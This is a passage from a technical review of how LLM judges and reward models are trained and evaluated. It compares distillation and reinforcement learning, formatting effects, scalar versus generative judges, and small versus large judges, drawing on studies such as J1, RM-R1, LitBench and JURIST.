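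The case for adding reinforcement learning to distillation is stronger. Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the distilled judge averaged 79.2% before reinforcement learning and 81.2% after it. Chen and colleagues also tried continuing with supervised learning, training the distilled judge on the full dataset to give verdicts without rationales. That judge averaged 77.8%, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. On RMB, reinforcement learning raised the distilled judge's score from 72.0% to 73.0%, while further supervised learning lowered it to 65.4%. However, the two judges differ both in how they were trained and in whether they write a rationale.

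An example from the 14-billion-parameter judges suggests that distillation may improve the criteria a judge sets. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained with reinforcement learning alone set criteria of relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and chose a bare list of 11 symptoms. The judge trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning gave accuracy the greatest weight and chose a shorter list with explanations, objecting that vision loss is not typical of the disease. Its criteria are better, but its objection is doubtful, since vision problems are a well-known complication. One example cannot show how often distillation improves the criteria.

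### Gains from better formatting

If a program cannot find a verdict in the judge's output, the judgement usually counts as wrong. Measured accuracy therefore depends on formatting as well as on judgement:

measured accuracy = (1 − u) × a

If judgements without a readable verdict count as wrong, training can raise a judge's measured accuracy without making it any better at telling good answers from bad. For example, if a judge is right in 85% of its readable verdicts, and training cuts the share of judgements without one from 7% to 1%, its measured accuracy rises from 79.1% to 84.2%.

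In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were badly formatted after distillation, for instance because the judge repeated itself or never stopped writing. Reinforcement learning reduced this to under 1%, and the paper attributes most of the improvement from this stage to that change.

The reward makes this result less surprising. An invalid grade earns −1, and a valid one, from 0 to 9, earns

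(81 − (predicted grade − label)²) / 81

A grade off by one point therefore earns 0.99, and one off by three still earns 0.89. When a group contains an invalid output, the penalty for it is much larger than the differences between the valid grades. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 5–10% would put at least one invalid output in 34–57% of the eight-sample groups. Much of the early training signal therefore rewards finishing properly. A reward that penalised inaccurate grades more heavily might have taught the judge more about quality.

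Formatting matters much less in the medical study. De Oliveira and colleagues report that unreadable answers made up 2.3% of the untuned model's errors, 2.8% after supervised learning, 3.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 1.6% after both. The judge trained with reinforcement learning alone was wrong on 31% of pairs, so only about 1% of all its answers were unreadable, compared with about 0.6% for the untuned model. That difference accounts for less than half a point of the judge's six-point drop in accuracy. The rest of the drop came from readable verdicts that were wrong.

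Liu and colleagues gave no reward for formatting and relied on a strong KL penalty to preserve the format. They found that with a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report what share of the judges' outputs was unreadable before and after each stage, so some of the one or two points that reinforcement learning added could come from better formatting.

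### Length and stability

The supervised stage also affects the length of the judge's rationales. Chen and colleagues tracked two 14-billion-parameter judges during reinforcement learning. The judge trained without distillation wrote steadily longer rationales, and its reward fell sharply near the end of training. The distilled judge's rationales started out longer, became shorter and then grew again, while its reward rose smoothly.

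*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related kind of evaluator, a critic that writes out its reasoning before predicting how much reward another model will earn. The critic's mean squared error was 0.051 with both stages and 0.056 with reinforcement learning alone, and the length of its reasoning fluctuated much more without the supervised stage. The paper calls the supervised stage "beneficial rather than necessary".

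Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, used long supervised examples. A reasoning model judged each pair of answers several times, and they kept the longest judgement that agreed with the human preference label, expecting long judgements to contain more second thoughts and checks. They then trained Llama models, which had not learned to reason at length, on these judgements. The trained judge also learned the teacher's wordiness, so they used GRPO to refine its reasoning. The reward depends only on the verdict. In one version, the judge also states the strength of the preference on a scale from −3 to 3, excluding zero, and earns 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for choosing the right answer with the wrong strength.

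With about 6,000 training examples, Think-RM outperformed a scalar reward model and an ordinary generative judge by 8% on RM-Bench. This result supports the method as a whole, including the long rationales, but does not show how much each of the two training stages contributed. The reward does not directly favour brevity, so any shortening has to come from shorter judgements being right more often.

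### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most on reinforcement learning without a supervised stage, which lowered the medical judge's score by six points but raised DeepSeek-GRM's by 2.6 and *RM-R1*'s by 5.0. The medical judge may have done worse because its starting model was weak. It was much smaller than the other two, and Chen and colleagues argue that smaller models often fail to discover good criteria for chat requests through reinforcement learning alone.

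However, J1 also started from a Llama model of the same size without a supervised stage, and it gained about 16 points on RewardBench with the reward and settings that de Oliveira and colleagues copied. The results for Qwen3 do not fit the explanation either. Adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised agreement with gpt-oss-120b by 0.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter judge (from 85.1 to 85.9) and by 3.4 for the 8-billion-parameter one (from 86.0 to 89.3). Judges of this type were also less useful as a source of reward when trained without distillation.

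A model doesn't need prior training in reasoning for reinforcement learning to make it a better judge. Qwen3 models can already reason at length before answering, which may explain why the 4-billion-parameter judge hardly needed distillation. But the Gemma and Qwen-2.5 models behind DeepSeek-GRM and *RM-R1* had no such training, and both improved with reinforcement learning alone. Prior training in reasoning may still be a good substitute for distillation on judgements. Some *RM-R1* judges started from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The one with 32 billion parameters averaged 81.5% on the three benchmarks, about the same as the judge of that size trained on example judgements, which averaged 81.2%. The one with 7 billion parameters averaged 69.2%, compared with 73.9% for its counterpart.

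The type of task explains some of the pattern. In *RM-R1*, reinforcement learning helped most with reasoning and hard chat, and distillation mainly restored the performance that reinforcement learning had lost on ordinary chat. In the medical study, the second stage helped on tasks that require checking details. *JudgeLRM* also reported smaller gains from supervised learning where more of the comparisons required reasoning. MedCalc is an exception. It is all about checking values, so reinforcement learning alone should have helped, but it was one of the two tasks where accuracy fell most.

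The reward was accuracy on pairs from the same five tasks used for testing, so successful training should have raised the test score or at worst left it unchanged. A general drop suggests that the optimisation went wrong. De Oliveira and colleagues report that Qwen models trained with the same software often produced badly formatted output, and they left those results out. Chen and colleagues saw similar instability when they trained without distillation and the reward collapsed. The medical result is therefore reasonable evidence that a supervised stage makes reinforcement learning less likely to fail, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning needs prior medical knowledge.

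In all four studies, a stronger model wrote the example judgements. This complicates the comparisons, because the supervised stage brought in outside knowledge as well as preparing the judge for reinforcement learning. The effect of that knowledge should be greatest in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where gpt-oss-120b supplied both the labels and the reasoning behind them, so the judge could learn how its labels were produced. With human labels, a teacher can only guess at the annotator's reasons. To separate preparation from outside knowledge, researchers could use the judge's own filtered judgements for the cold start, as FARE does for its supervised training, and then apply reinforcement learning.

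### Whether two stages are worth the cost

A supervised cold start can be small. *CE-RM* (2026) uses about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, which judged each case under three sets of criteria. *CE-RM* kept a case only if the preferred answer scored higher under all three. *RM-R1* used 8,700 examples for its cold start, then 64,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. The judge wrote seven judgements per pair, or about 450,000 for each pass through the data.

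Reinforcement learning can also take much more computing time than supervised learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, two or three passes of distillation took around 160–240 GPU-hours, while 100–200 steps of reinforcement learning took around 640–1,280. DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage took longer than its reinforcement learning, at 19.2 hours on 128 GPUs compared with 15.6, but most of the supervised data consisted of general instructions. None of these figures includes the teacher's computing time.

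When a teacher is available, a small cold start seems worth doing even if it adds only a point, because it takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning and makes that stage more stable. Reinforcement learning is harder to justify when its main benefit is better formatting, because retrying can fix most formatting failures. If failures are independent, a judge that fails to give a readable verdict 10% of the time would fail only 1% of the time with one retry. The two points that reinforcement learning added to *RM-R1*'s average, and its gains on PICO and MedCalc, are better reasons to use it.

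A supervised judge can also help choose the data for the second stage. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 50,000 examples and then had them judge each remaining pair eight times. They kept pairs with two to six correct verdicts and used only 5,000 of these for reinforcement learning. If the share of correct verdicts for each pair reflects the judge's true accuracy, at least 90% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong verdicts when reinforcement learning begins, so few would be wasted.

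## Trained judges compared with untuned judges and scalar reward models

The fairest baseline for a trained judge is the same model before training, with the same prompt, order of answers and number of sampled judgements. Changing the prompt, answer order or number of samples can change a score as much as training does. In the DeepSeek-GRM study, Liu and colleagues raised an untuned Gemma-2-27B from 59.1% to 64.0% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs by having it write principles before judging. Their finished judge outscored a simpler generative judge, built from the same model, by an average of 0.9 points with one sampled judgement per case and 3.0 points with eight.

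Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, measured how answer order affects 50 open-weight judges. Averaging each judge's scores over both orders raised mean accuracy on eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5% without any training. Their results also show that unreadable outputs need a separate count, since one 24-billion-parameter model gave a verdict in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning and every time afterwards.

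Only test labels supplied by people can show whether training brings a judge closer to human preferences, and the gains are often much smaller on those labels than on others.

### J1 before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues tested each J1 judge against the model it started from. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper adds a judge built from Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length before this training. All three judges learned from the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, with no human preference labels. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a pair counts as correct only if the judge gives the right verdict with the two responses in both orders.

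| Benchmark | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 56.4 → 60.3 | 65.9 → 66.3 | about 66.5–66.9 → 66.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 → 59.2 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 66.5 → 76.8 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 → 85.7 | 85.4 → 93.3 | 90.9 → 93.6 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 → 73.4 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 88.1 → 90.3 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 → 42.0 | 48.6 → 60.0 | 70.8 → 71.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 → 48.3 | 52.2 → 69.3 | 70.0 → 77.1 |

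For Qwen3-32B, Whitehouse and colleagues publish only the average of the two PPE scores, so the human-vote figures come from subtraction. The starting figure is a range because the gain they report differs slightly from the difference between the scores they report.

Every judge improved on every benchmark with definite errors to find, but Qwen3-32B's 0.6-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to two pairs out of 350. On human votes, only the 8-billion-parameter judge clearly improved, gaining 3.9 points, though it started not far above chance. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 0.4 points, which could be noise even with 10,200 pairs, and the Qwen judge gained almost nothing.

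J1's training data probably explains much of this. The worse answers in that data either responded to a distorted version of the request or got a mathematics problem wrong, so the judge learned to look for these faults. Chatbot Arena visitors often choose between two answers that have neither fault, and may vote based on tone or level of detail. Noise in single votes limits every judge's score, but it can't fully explain this result, because Liu and colleagues list an untuned GPT-4o at 67.1% on the same benchmark.

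Some of J1's other gains come from learning to reason at length, which doesn't require training on judgements. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about general problems. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 80.8% on RM-Bench, so general reasoning accounts for up to 11.3 points of J1's 13.2-point gain there. It scored only 86.9% on RewardBench, against J1's 93.3%, and its 46.0% on JudgeBench was lower than the untuned model's score. Training on judgements therefore seems to matter more on those two benchmarks.

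The Qwen results fit this account, since a model that already reasons has less to gain from training. J1's training raised the average benchmark score by 13.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 10.7 for the 70-billion-parameter one and 3.5 for Qwen3-32B. Untuned Qwen3-32B averaged 77.3%, higher than the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama judge's 75.0%. Switching from the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model to untuned Qwen3-32B would therefore have raised the average more than training the Llama model did.

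The exception is PPE's correctness pairs, where Qwen3-32B gained more than either Llama model. Its largest gain, from 53.6% to 68.6%, was on answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. J1's training pairs contained mathematics problems and ordinary chatbot requests but no dedicated science set, so some of what the judge learned carried over to science questions. Training on both pairwise and pointwise judging also contributed to the gain on the correctness pairs. A Qwen judge trained only on pairwise judging reached 74.6% on them, 2.2 points less than the judge trained on both.

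### Scalar reward models on human votes

A scalar reward model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, scored 68.3% on PPE's human votes, two points above the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge. The two differ in starting model and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about whether numeric scores or written judgments work better. Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training several kinds of evaluator from Gemma-2-27B on all the compatible parts of DeepSeek-GRM's training data.

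| Evaluator | Human votes | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (DeepSeek-BTRM-27B) | 68.3% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Written critique, then a scalar score (CLoud) | 67.1% | 62.4% | 82.0% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 64.7% | 59.8% | 86.0% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 65.3% | 60.4% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
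| The same, with a second model choosing which judgements count | 67.2% | 63.2% | 90.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM's single judgements by 3.6 points on human votes and 6.9 on correctness, but lost by 4.3 on RewardBench and 11.1 on RMB. Liu and colleagues describe this unevenness as a bias towards particular domains and see DeepSeek-GRM's steadier scores as its main advantage. Based on this table, the scalar model is still the better choice for predicting how chatbot users will vote.

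One possible reason for its lead is that DeepSeek-GRM gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, which produces ties, and Liu and colleagues settled ties at random. If a share t of pairs tie and the judge is right on a share a of the rest, its accuracy is

(1 − t)a + t/2

Ties account for little of the gap. They can lower accuracy, since a judge that ties on 10% of pairs and is right on 66.3% of the others scores 64.7% overall. But adding up the scores from 32 judgements should remove most ties, and it raised accuracy on human votes by only 0.6 points.

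The training objective is a more likely cause. A scalar model is trained only on which answer won, so it can pick up patterns in people's choices that nobody has put into words. A generative judge has to derive its score from written criteria, and may lose some of that information in doing so. CLoud's result fits this explanation. The model writes a critique but takes its score from a trained output layer, and it came within 1.2 points of the scalar model on human votes.

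The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. There, a scalar model trained to predict whether a judgement is correct picked the best 16 of the 32 judgements, which closed most of the gap. But this method needs a second 27-billion-parameter model and 32 judgements for every case, so it takes much more compute than a single scalar score and still doesn't quite match it.

The scalar model may also learn undesirable preferences. Voters may reward length and formatting, and a model fitted directly to their choices can learn to do the same. In the PaTaRM experiments, the scalar model did much worse than the generative judge on RM-Bench, which varies those features. Liu and colleagues did not test their scalar model for this bias.

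Scalar reward models do not always agree well with people. Liu and colleagues also list published results for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a scalar model with 340 billion parameters, which scored 92.0% on RewardBench but 59.3% on the human votes in PPE. ArmoRM, a much smaller scalar model, scored 90.4% and 60.6% on the same two tests. Both did worse on the human votes than untuned general-purpose models such as Llama-3.1-70B (65.3%), so training data seems to matter more than the form of the output.

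The best generative judges now beat these scalar models at judging correctness. J1's 70-billion-parameter judge scored 72.9% on PPE's correctness pairs, compared with 66.7% for DeepSeek-BTRM-27B. The scalar model scored higher only on the programming problems, 68.8% to 66.0%.

### LitBench and readers' votes

Training a judge on votes from the same community that supplied the test labels can clearly improve it. On LitBench, where Reddit upvotes decide which of two stories is better, Fein and colleagues compared prompted models with judges they had trained on 43,827 older pairs.

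| Judge | Writes reasons before the verdict | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models, untuned | Yes | 56–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untuned judge | Yes | 73% |
| Scalar reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama | No | 78% |
| Generative judge from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen | No | 78% |
| Generative judge trained to write reasons | Yes | 72% |

The five-point lead over Claude is too large to be due to chance with 2,480 test pairs. Fein and colleagues gave the untuned judges a reasonably fair test. They chose the best of five prompts on separate validation pairs and averaged each judge's accuracy over both orders of each pair. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, but it produced worse prompts.

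The untuned judges had to explain their choices before giving them and the best trained judges did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Writing reasons lowered the trained judges' scores by six points. If it lowers Claude's score by a similar amount, the gain from training is smaller than it looks. Among judges that wrote reasons, the trained one scored a point below Claude. Fein and colleagues don't report results for an untuned Claude asked only for a letter, which would have been the natural control.

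Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality. The judge may also have lost accuracy because it learned to imitate rationales from GPT-4.1, and the untuned OpenAI models in the comparison agreed with readers only about 70% of the time. A judge that developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning might have lost less accuracy, but Fein and colleagues did not train one.

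Even a linear model trained on the votes, using interpretable text features such as introspection and shifts in tone, predicted 61.2% of held-out votes, slightly more than the smaller untuned models. This suggests that those models did poorly partly because they lacked information about what this forum's users prefer.

### Untuned models that have overtaken the baselines

A trained judge's lead over "the best untuned judge" lasts only until someone releases a better model. The strongest untuned judge in LitBench was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison, and Whitehouse and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-mini and o3 and the original DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are several generations old and stronger ones have overtaken them, so the published results cannot show whether the trained judges would still lead. Gains over a judge's own starting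 model do not go out of date this way, but they are weaker evidence about whether training is worthwhile once better starting models exist.

By 2025, untuned models were ahead of trained judges on difficult reasoning. In the J4R study, Xu and colleagues used their own judge prompt to test general-purpose reasoning models on ReasoningJudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 65.1% and DeepSeek-R1 58.5%, while the 32-billion-parameter *RM-R1* judge, which was trained both to reason and to judge, scored 46.4%. On hard problems like these, the ability to solve the problem probably matters more than practice at judging.

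*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, from October 2026, compares a trained judge with more recent baselines. The judge grades single answers on six criteria, including whether an assistant filled in a tool's parameters correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1, an F1 score averaged over the possible grades, from 74.5 to 90.4. The best untuned model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 11.8 points lower than the trained judge. The training and test cases came from the same dataset, so the trained judge had seen many examples of how each criterion is applied in that dataset, whereas the larger models had only a prompt.

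### A judge of conceptual reasoning

A second recent comparison, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), uses a task with no answer key. The judge reads an argument in a field such as philosophy, decision theory or AI safety strategy, then rates a critique of it. The training ratings come from LMCA, a dataset of critiques scored by human experts. Few of these ratings have written comments, and explaining a rating takes an expert much longer than giving one, so the researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B by supervised learning on the ratings alone.

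The judge writes no rationale. It receives a request for one digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by the probabilities it gives them:

rating = Σₖ k × p(k)

If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 7.1. Training on this average alone would allow odd solutions, such as splitting the probability between 0 and 9 to express a middling rating. The training target is therefore a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating r:

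q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²), loss = −Σₖ q(k) ln p(k)

where σ sets the width of the curve. Digits close to the expert's rating cost the judge little, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

Judges are scored by a weighted ranking error, which is lower when they order critiques as the experts do. In a preliminary test, the untuned Qwen model had an error of 0.108 when it answered with a single digit and 0.100 when it wrote three chains of reasoning, so asking for only a digit worsened the baseline only slightly. The difference was larger for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had an error of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

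Fine-tuning reduced error on held-out critiques in all five train-test splits. It closed about half the gap between the untuned Qwen model and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model. The Anthropic models' scores were averages of three attempts, each with full reasoning, while the trained judge produced a digit in a single pass.

The judge might have improved further with more training, since training stopped after three passes through the data. In a follow-up on only one of the five divisions, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve, even though the twelve-pass run used 262 critiques instead of 343. The improvement is large for so little data.

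Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, experts rated some critiques 0.1 or lower out of 1. The untuned model gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones, while the trained judge scored none of them that high. Part of the contrast may reflect how the dataset was built. Judge models had filtered the model-written critiques, and this filtering favoured critiques that such models overrate.

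The trained judge might simply have learned to distrust the style of machine-written text. Rewriting the critiques to test this did not remove its advantage over the untuned model. Translating them into Mandarin gave weaker results. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the untuned model in two of the five divisions, although longer training on the follow-up division reduced the Mandarin error from 0.098 to 0.055. These checks rule out reliance on exact wording, but a cue that survives paraphrasing, such as a standard type of weak objection, could still explain some of the gain.

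### A case where fine-tuning lowered accuracy

Training on human labels does not always help. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned all the parameters of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 human preference labels, training it to output only the verdict. On 590 test pairs, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. They computed the untuned model's accuracy from the probabilities of the possible verdicts, so its failure to write readable verdicts did not lower this figure.

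A probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3%. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. The activations at each layer can be translated into a provisional verdict, and the probe learns how to combine these verdicts. This takes only 41 adjustable numbers, compared with the 23.6 billion that fine-tuning changes.

| Test pairs | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Probe |
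|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.7% | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| JudgeBench | 54.8% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| PKU-Safe (safety) | 71.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| All pairs | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |
| All except PKU-Safe | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% |

The overall figures include a fourth benchmark, LLMBar, in which the worse answer was designed to look better. Judging from the averages, safety pairs make up about 38% of the test, or around 225 pairs. After fine-tuning, the judge got about 33 fewer safety pairs right and about nine more of the other pairs right, so the fall in accuracy comes entirely from the safety pairs. A drop of that size on 225 pairs is very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall drop of 4.1 points is less certain, because Mukherjee and Sitaram did not keep the fine-tuned judge's individual verdicts and so could not test the drop pair by pair.

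The paper used a standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting its settings. It says that a tuned version might avoid the drop, and it does not claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuned judge mainly learned to answer in the expected format.

Part of the probe's lead comes from averaging over both answer orders, which alone produced about two-fifths of the gain over the raw verdicts for the 50 judges on eight benchmarks. The probe also did best where answer length predicts the label. A classifier that uses only answer length gets 96% of Mukherjee and Sitaram's RewardBench 2 pairs right, so length may account for part of the probe's 89.3%. But the probe had learned more than length. On LLMBar, a larger probe still averaged 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled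 the labels. The judges' own verdicts, averaged over both orders, were right only 45.6% of the time.

Fine-tuning did better than the probe in a separate comparison in the same paper. The fine-tuning method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. With equal numbers of human labels, the probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, and LoRA raised it to 72.4%. LoRA did better even on LLMBar, where probes do especially well, reaching 88.1% compared with the probe's 77.4%.

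## Small trained judges compared with larger ones

Judges often run many thousands of times, so developers have good reason to keep them small. When two judges have the same training, the larger one is usually more accurate. A small trained judge can still match a much larger untuned model, but mostly on material similar to its training data.

### Different sizes with the same training

In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes with the same two-stage method. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the judges scored 73.9% with 7 billion parameters, 77.8% with 14 billion and 81.2% with 32 billion. Scores rose with size on all three benchmarks, and most on RM-Bench (from 70.2% to 79.1%). Scalar reward models improve less reliably with size. In the same comparison, the InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters averaged 73.9%, while the 20-billion-parameter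 version averaged 73.6%.

J1 shows a similar advantage for larger judges. The middle column below compares the two trained Llama judges, and the last column compares the small trained judge with the large model before training.

| Benchmark | Trained 70B minus trained 8B | Trained 8B minus untuned 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | +6.0 | −5.6 |
| PPE, correctness | +13.7 | −6.5 |
| RewardBench | +7.6 | +0.3 |
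| RM-Bench | +9.3 | +3.9 |
| JudgeBench | +18.0 | −6.6 |
| FollowBenchEval | +21.0 | −3.9 |

The judges differ in more than size, because Whitehouse and colleagues started the larger one from a later Llama release (3.3 instead of 3.1). The gaps on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are wider partly because a judge gets credit there only if it reaches the right verdict with the two responses in both orders.

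The two studies differ on which models gain most from training. Chen and colleagues found that the relative improvement grew roughly linearly with model size, and they extended the line to 72 billion parameters, but it is based on only three models. In J1, the smaller judge gained more than the larger one.

Tong and colleagues tested more sizes with Scientific Judge, which they trained with GRPO to predict which of two papers has more citations. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 pairs from the same period as the training data and on 904 later pairs, from 2025. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both presentation orders.

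| Starting model | Untuned | Trained | Trained, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 28.0% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2% | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 58.2% | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 58.7% |

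Within the Qwen2.5 family, each increase in size helps less than the one before. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters adds 10.9 points on the main test, while going from 14 to 32 billion adds 1.6 points, or 16 pairs. The smallest model gains the most from training, but its starting score of 5.3% is far below the 25% expected from independent guessing. It must have either favoured one position almost every time or failed to give readable verdicts, so much of its gain comes from fixing those faults.

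The choice of starting model can matter more than size. The trained Llama judge scored lower than a Qwen judge less than a fifth of its size. On the 2025 papers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge by seven points. The Qwen3 models are newer, so they may know more about the topics that drew attention in 2025.

### Small trained judges against large untuned models

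In the J1 table, training made up for most, but not all, of the difference in size between an 8-billion-parameter judge and an untuned 70-billion-parameter model. The trained judge beat the larger model clearly on RM-Bench and narrowly on RewardBench, but lost on the other four measures.

A better-known claim comes from *RM-R1*, where a 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.6% and GPT-4o 77.7%. This comparison dates from 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The judge's lead comes mainly from one benchmark:

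| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 14B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | 88.9% | 81.5% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| RM-R1, 14B, from an ordinary Qwen model | 88.2% | 76.1% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 86.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 77.7% |

GPT-4o was better on RMB. The judge with the larger lead started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so part of its success comes from a far larger model. The other 14-billion-parameter judge started from an ordinary Qwen model and only tied with GPT-4o.

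The 30-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge was compared with newer models. It scored 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, 78.5% for MiniMax-M3 and 76.4% for GLM-5.1. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 pairs out of 1,000, too few to show which is the better judge. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers and worse on mathematics and physics. Matching GPT-5.4 is still impressive for a model of this size, but Scientific Judge had the advantage of training on pairs labelled in the same way as the test pairs, whereas GPT-5.4 was only given a prompt.

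### JudgeLRM's conflicting scores

*JudgeLRM* reports that its 3-billion-parameter judge surpasses GPT-4, but in RM-R1's tests JudgeLRM averages 64.3%, 13.4 points below GPT-4o. These results can both be correct because they come from different benchmarks.

The claim that the small judge beats GPT-4 is based on PandaLM's test set of about 1,000 human-labelled comparisons. Chen and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter judge agreed with those labels 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. They took GPT-4's score from earlier published work instead of rerunning the model with their own prompt. Even the untuned Qwen model from which the judge was trained agreed with the labels slightly more often than GPT-4, at 68.5%, although its F1 was lower. This makes the benchmark weak evidence that the trained judge is better than GPT-4 in general.

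PandaLM, a 2023 benchmark, compares answers that small models of that time gave to everyday requests. JudgeLRM's training data, which GPT-4 labelled, suits that kind of test. The RM-R1 benchmarks also cover safety, code and mathematics, and RM-Bench depends on detecting subtle errors. JudgeLRM scored 75.2% on RewardBench, 64.7% on RM-Bench and 53.1% on RMB. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which also started from a Qwen2.5 model, averaged 73.9% over the three. But that judge had trained on preference pairs about chat, safety, mathematics and code, so its training data suited these benchmarks, just as JudgeLRM's suited PandaLM.

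### A small judge as a source of reward

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) compared a small trained judge with a large prompted one by using each to train another model. The small judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on synthetic labels, including about 75,000 examples for judging quality, in which a larger model was used to worsen one of two passages. The large judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge compared eight continuations of a text at a time, and its choices guided further training of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model.

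| Judge used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average on standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Trained Llama, 8B | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Prompted GPT-OSS-120B | 84.3% | 51.1% |

The 12-point gap in win rate is substantial, although Tan and colleagues describe the small judge as "not far behind". Win rate favours the larger judge, because that judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also decided the wins, using the same prompt as in training. The larger judge also came out ahead on the standard tests, which avoid this problem because they have fixed answers. The small judge produced around 60% of the larger one's gains by either measure, with 2.0 points compared with 3.5 on the standard tests and 22 points compared with 34 in win rate.

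### JURIST and the choice between programs

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained *JURIST*, a much smaller judge with 1.7 billion parameters, for the narrower job of choosing between computer programs written to solve the same problem. Its training labels come from unit tests, which show whether each program works. After training, the judge is given only the problem and the programs. It compares the programs in pairs for up to eight rounds and picks the one with the most votes.

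Plenty of older problems were available for training, but they were easier than the ones the judge would face, and weaker models had written the programs. Qin and colleagues therefore set aside a smaller group of later problems with programs by stronger models, and used it to decide how much each part of the older data should count. The weight αᵢ of a training example changes at each step by

Δαᵢ = β₁β₂ ⟨gᵢ, P g_later⟩

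where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, g_later is the gradient on the later problems, P is the optimiser's scaling, and β₁ and β₂ are learning rates. The weight rises if learning from the example also lowers the loss on the later problems. The main version has one weight for each combination of two programming sites and three levels of difficulty.

Over ten test runs, the judge with these weights chose a working program for 71.6% of hard problems, compared with 69.0% when every example counted equally. Simply adding the later problems to the training data gave 67.7%. The runs repeated the judging but not the training, so they do not show how much the gain would vary if the judge were retrained.

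The main test used 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, 61 of them hard. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote four programs for each problem. The Claude judges voted on pairs in the same way as JURIST.
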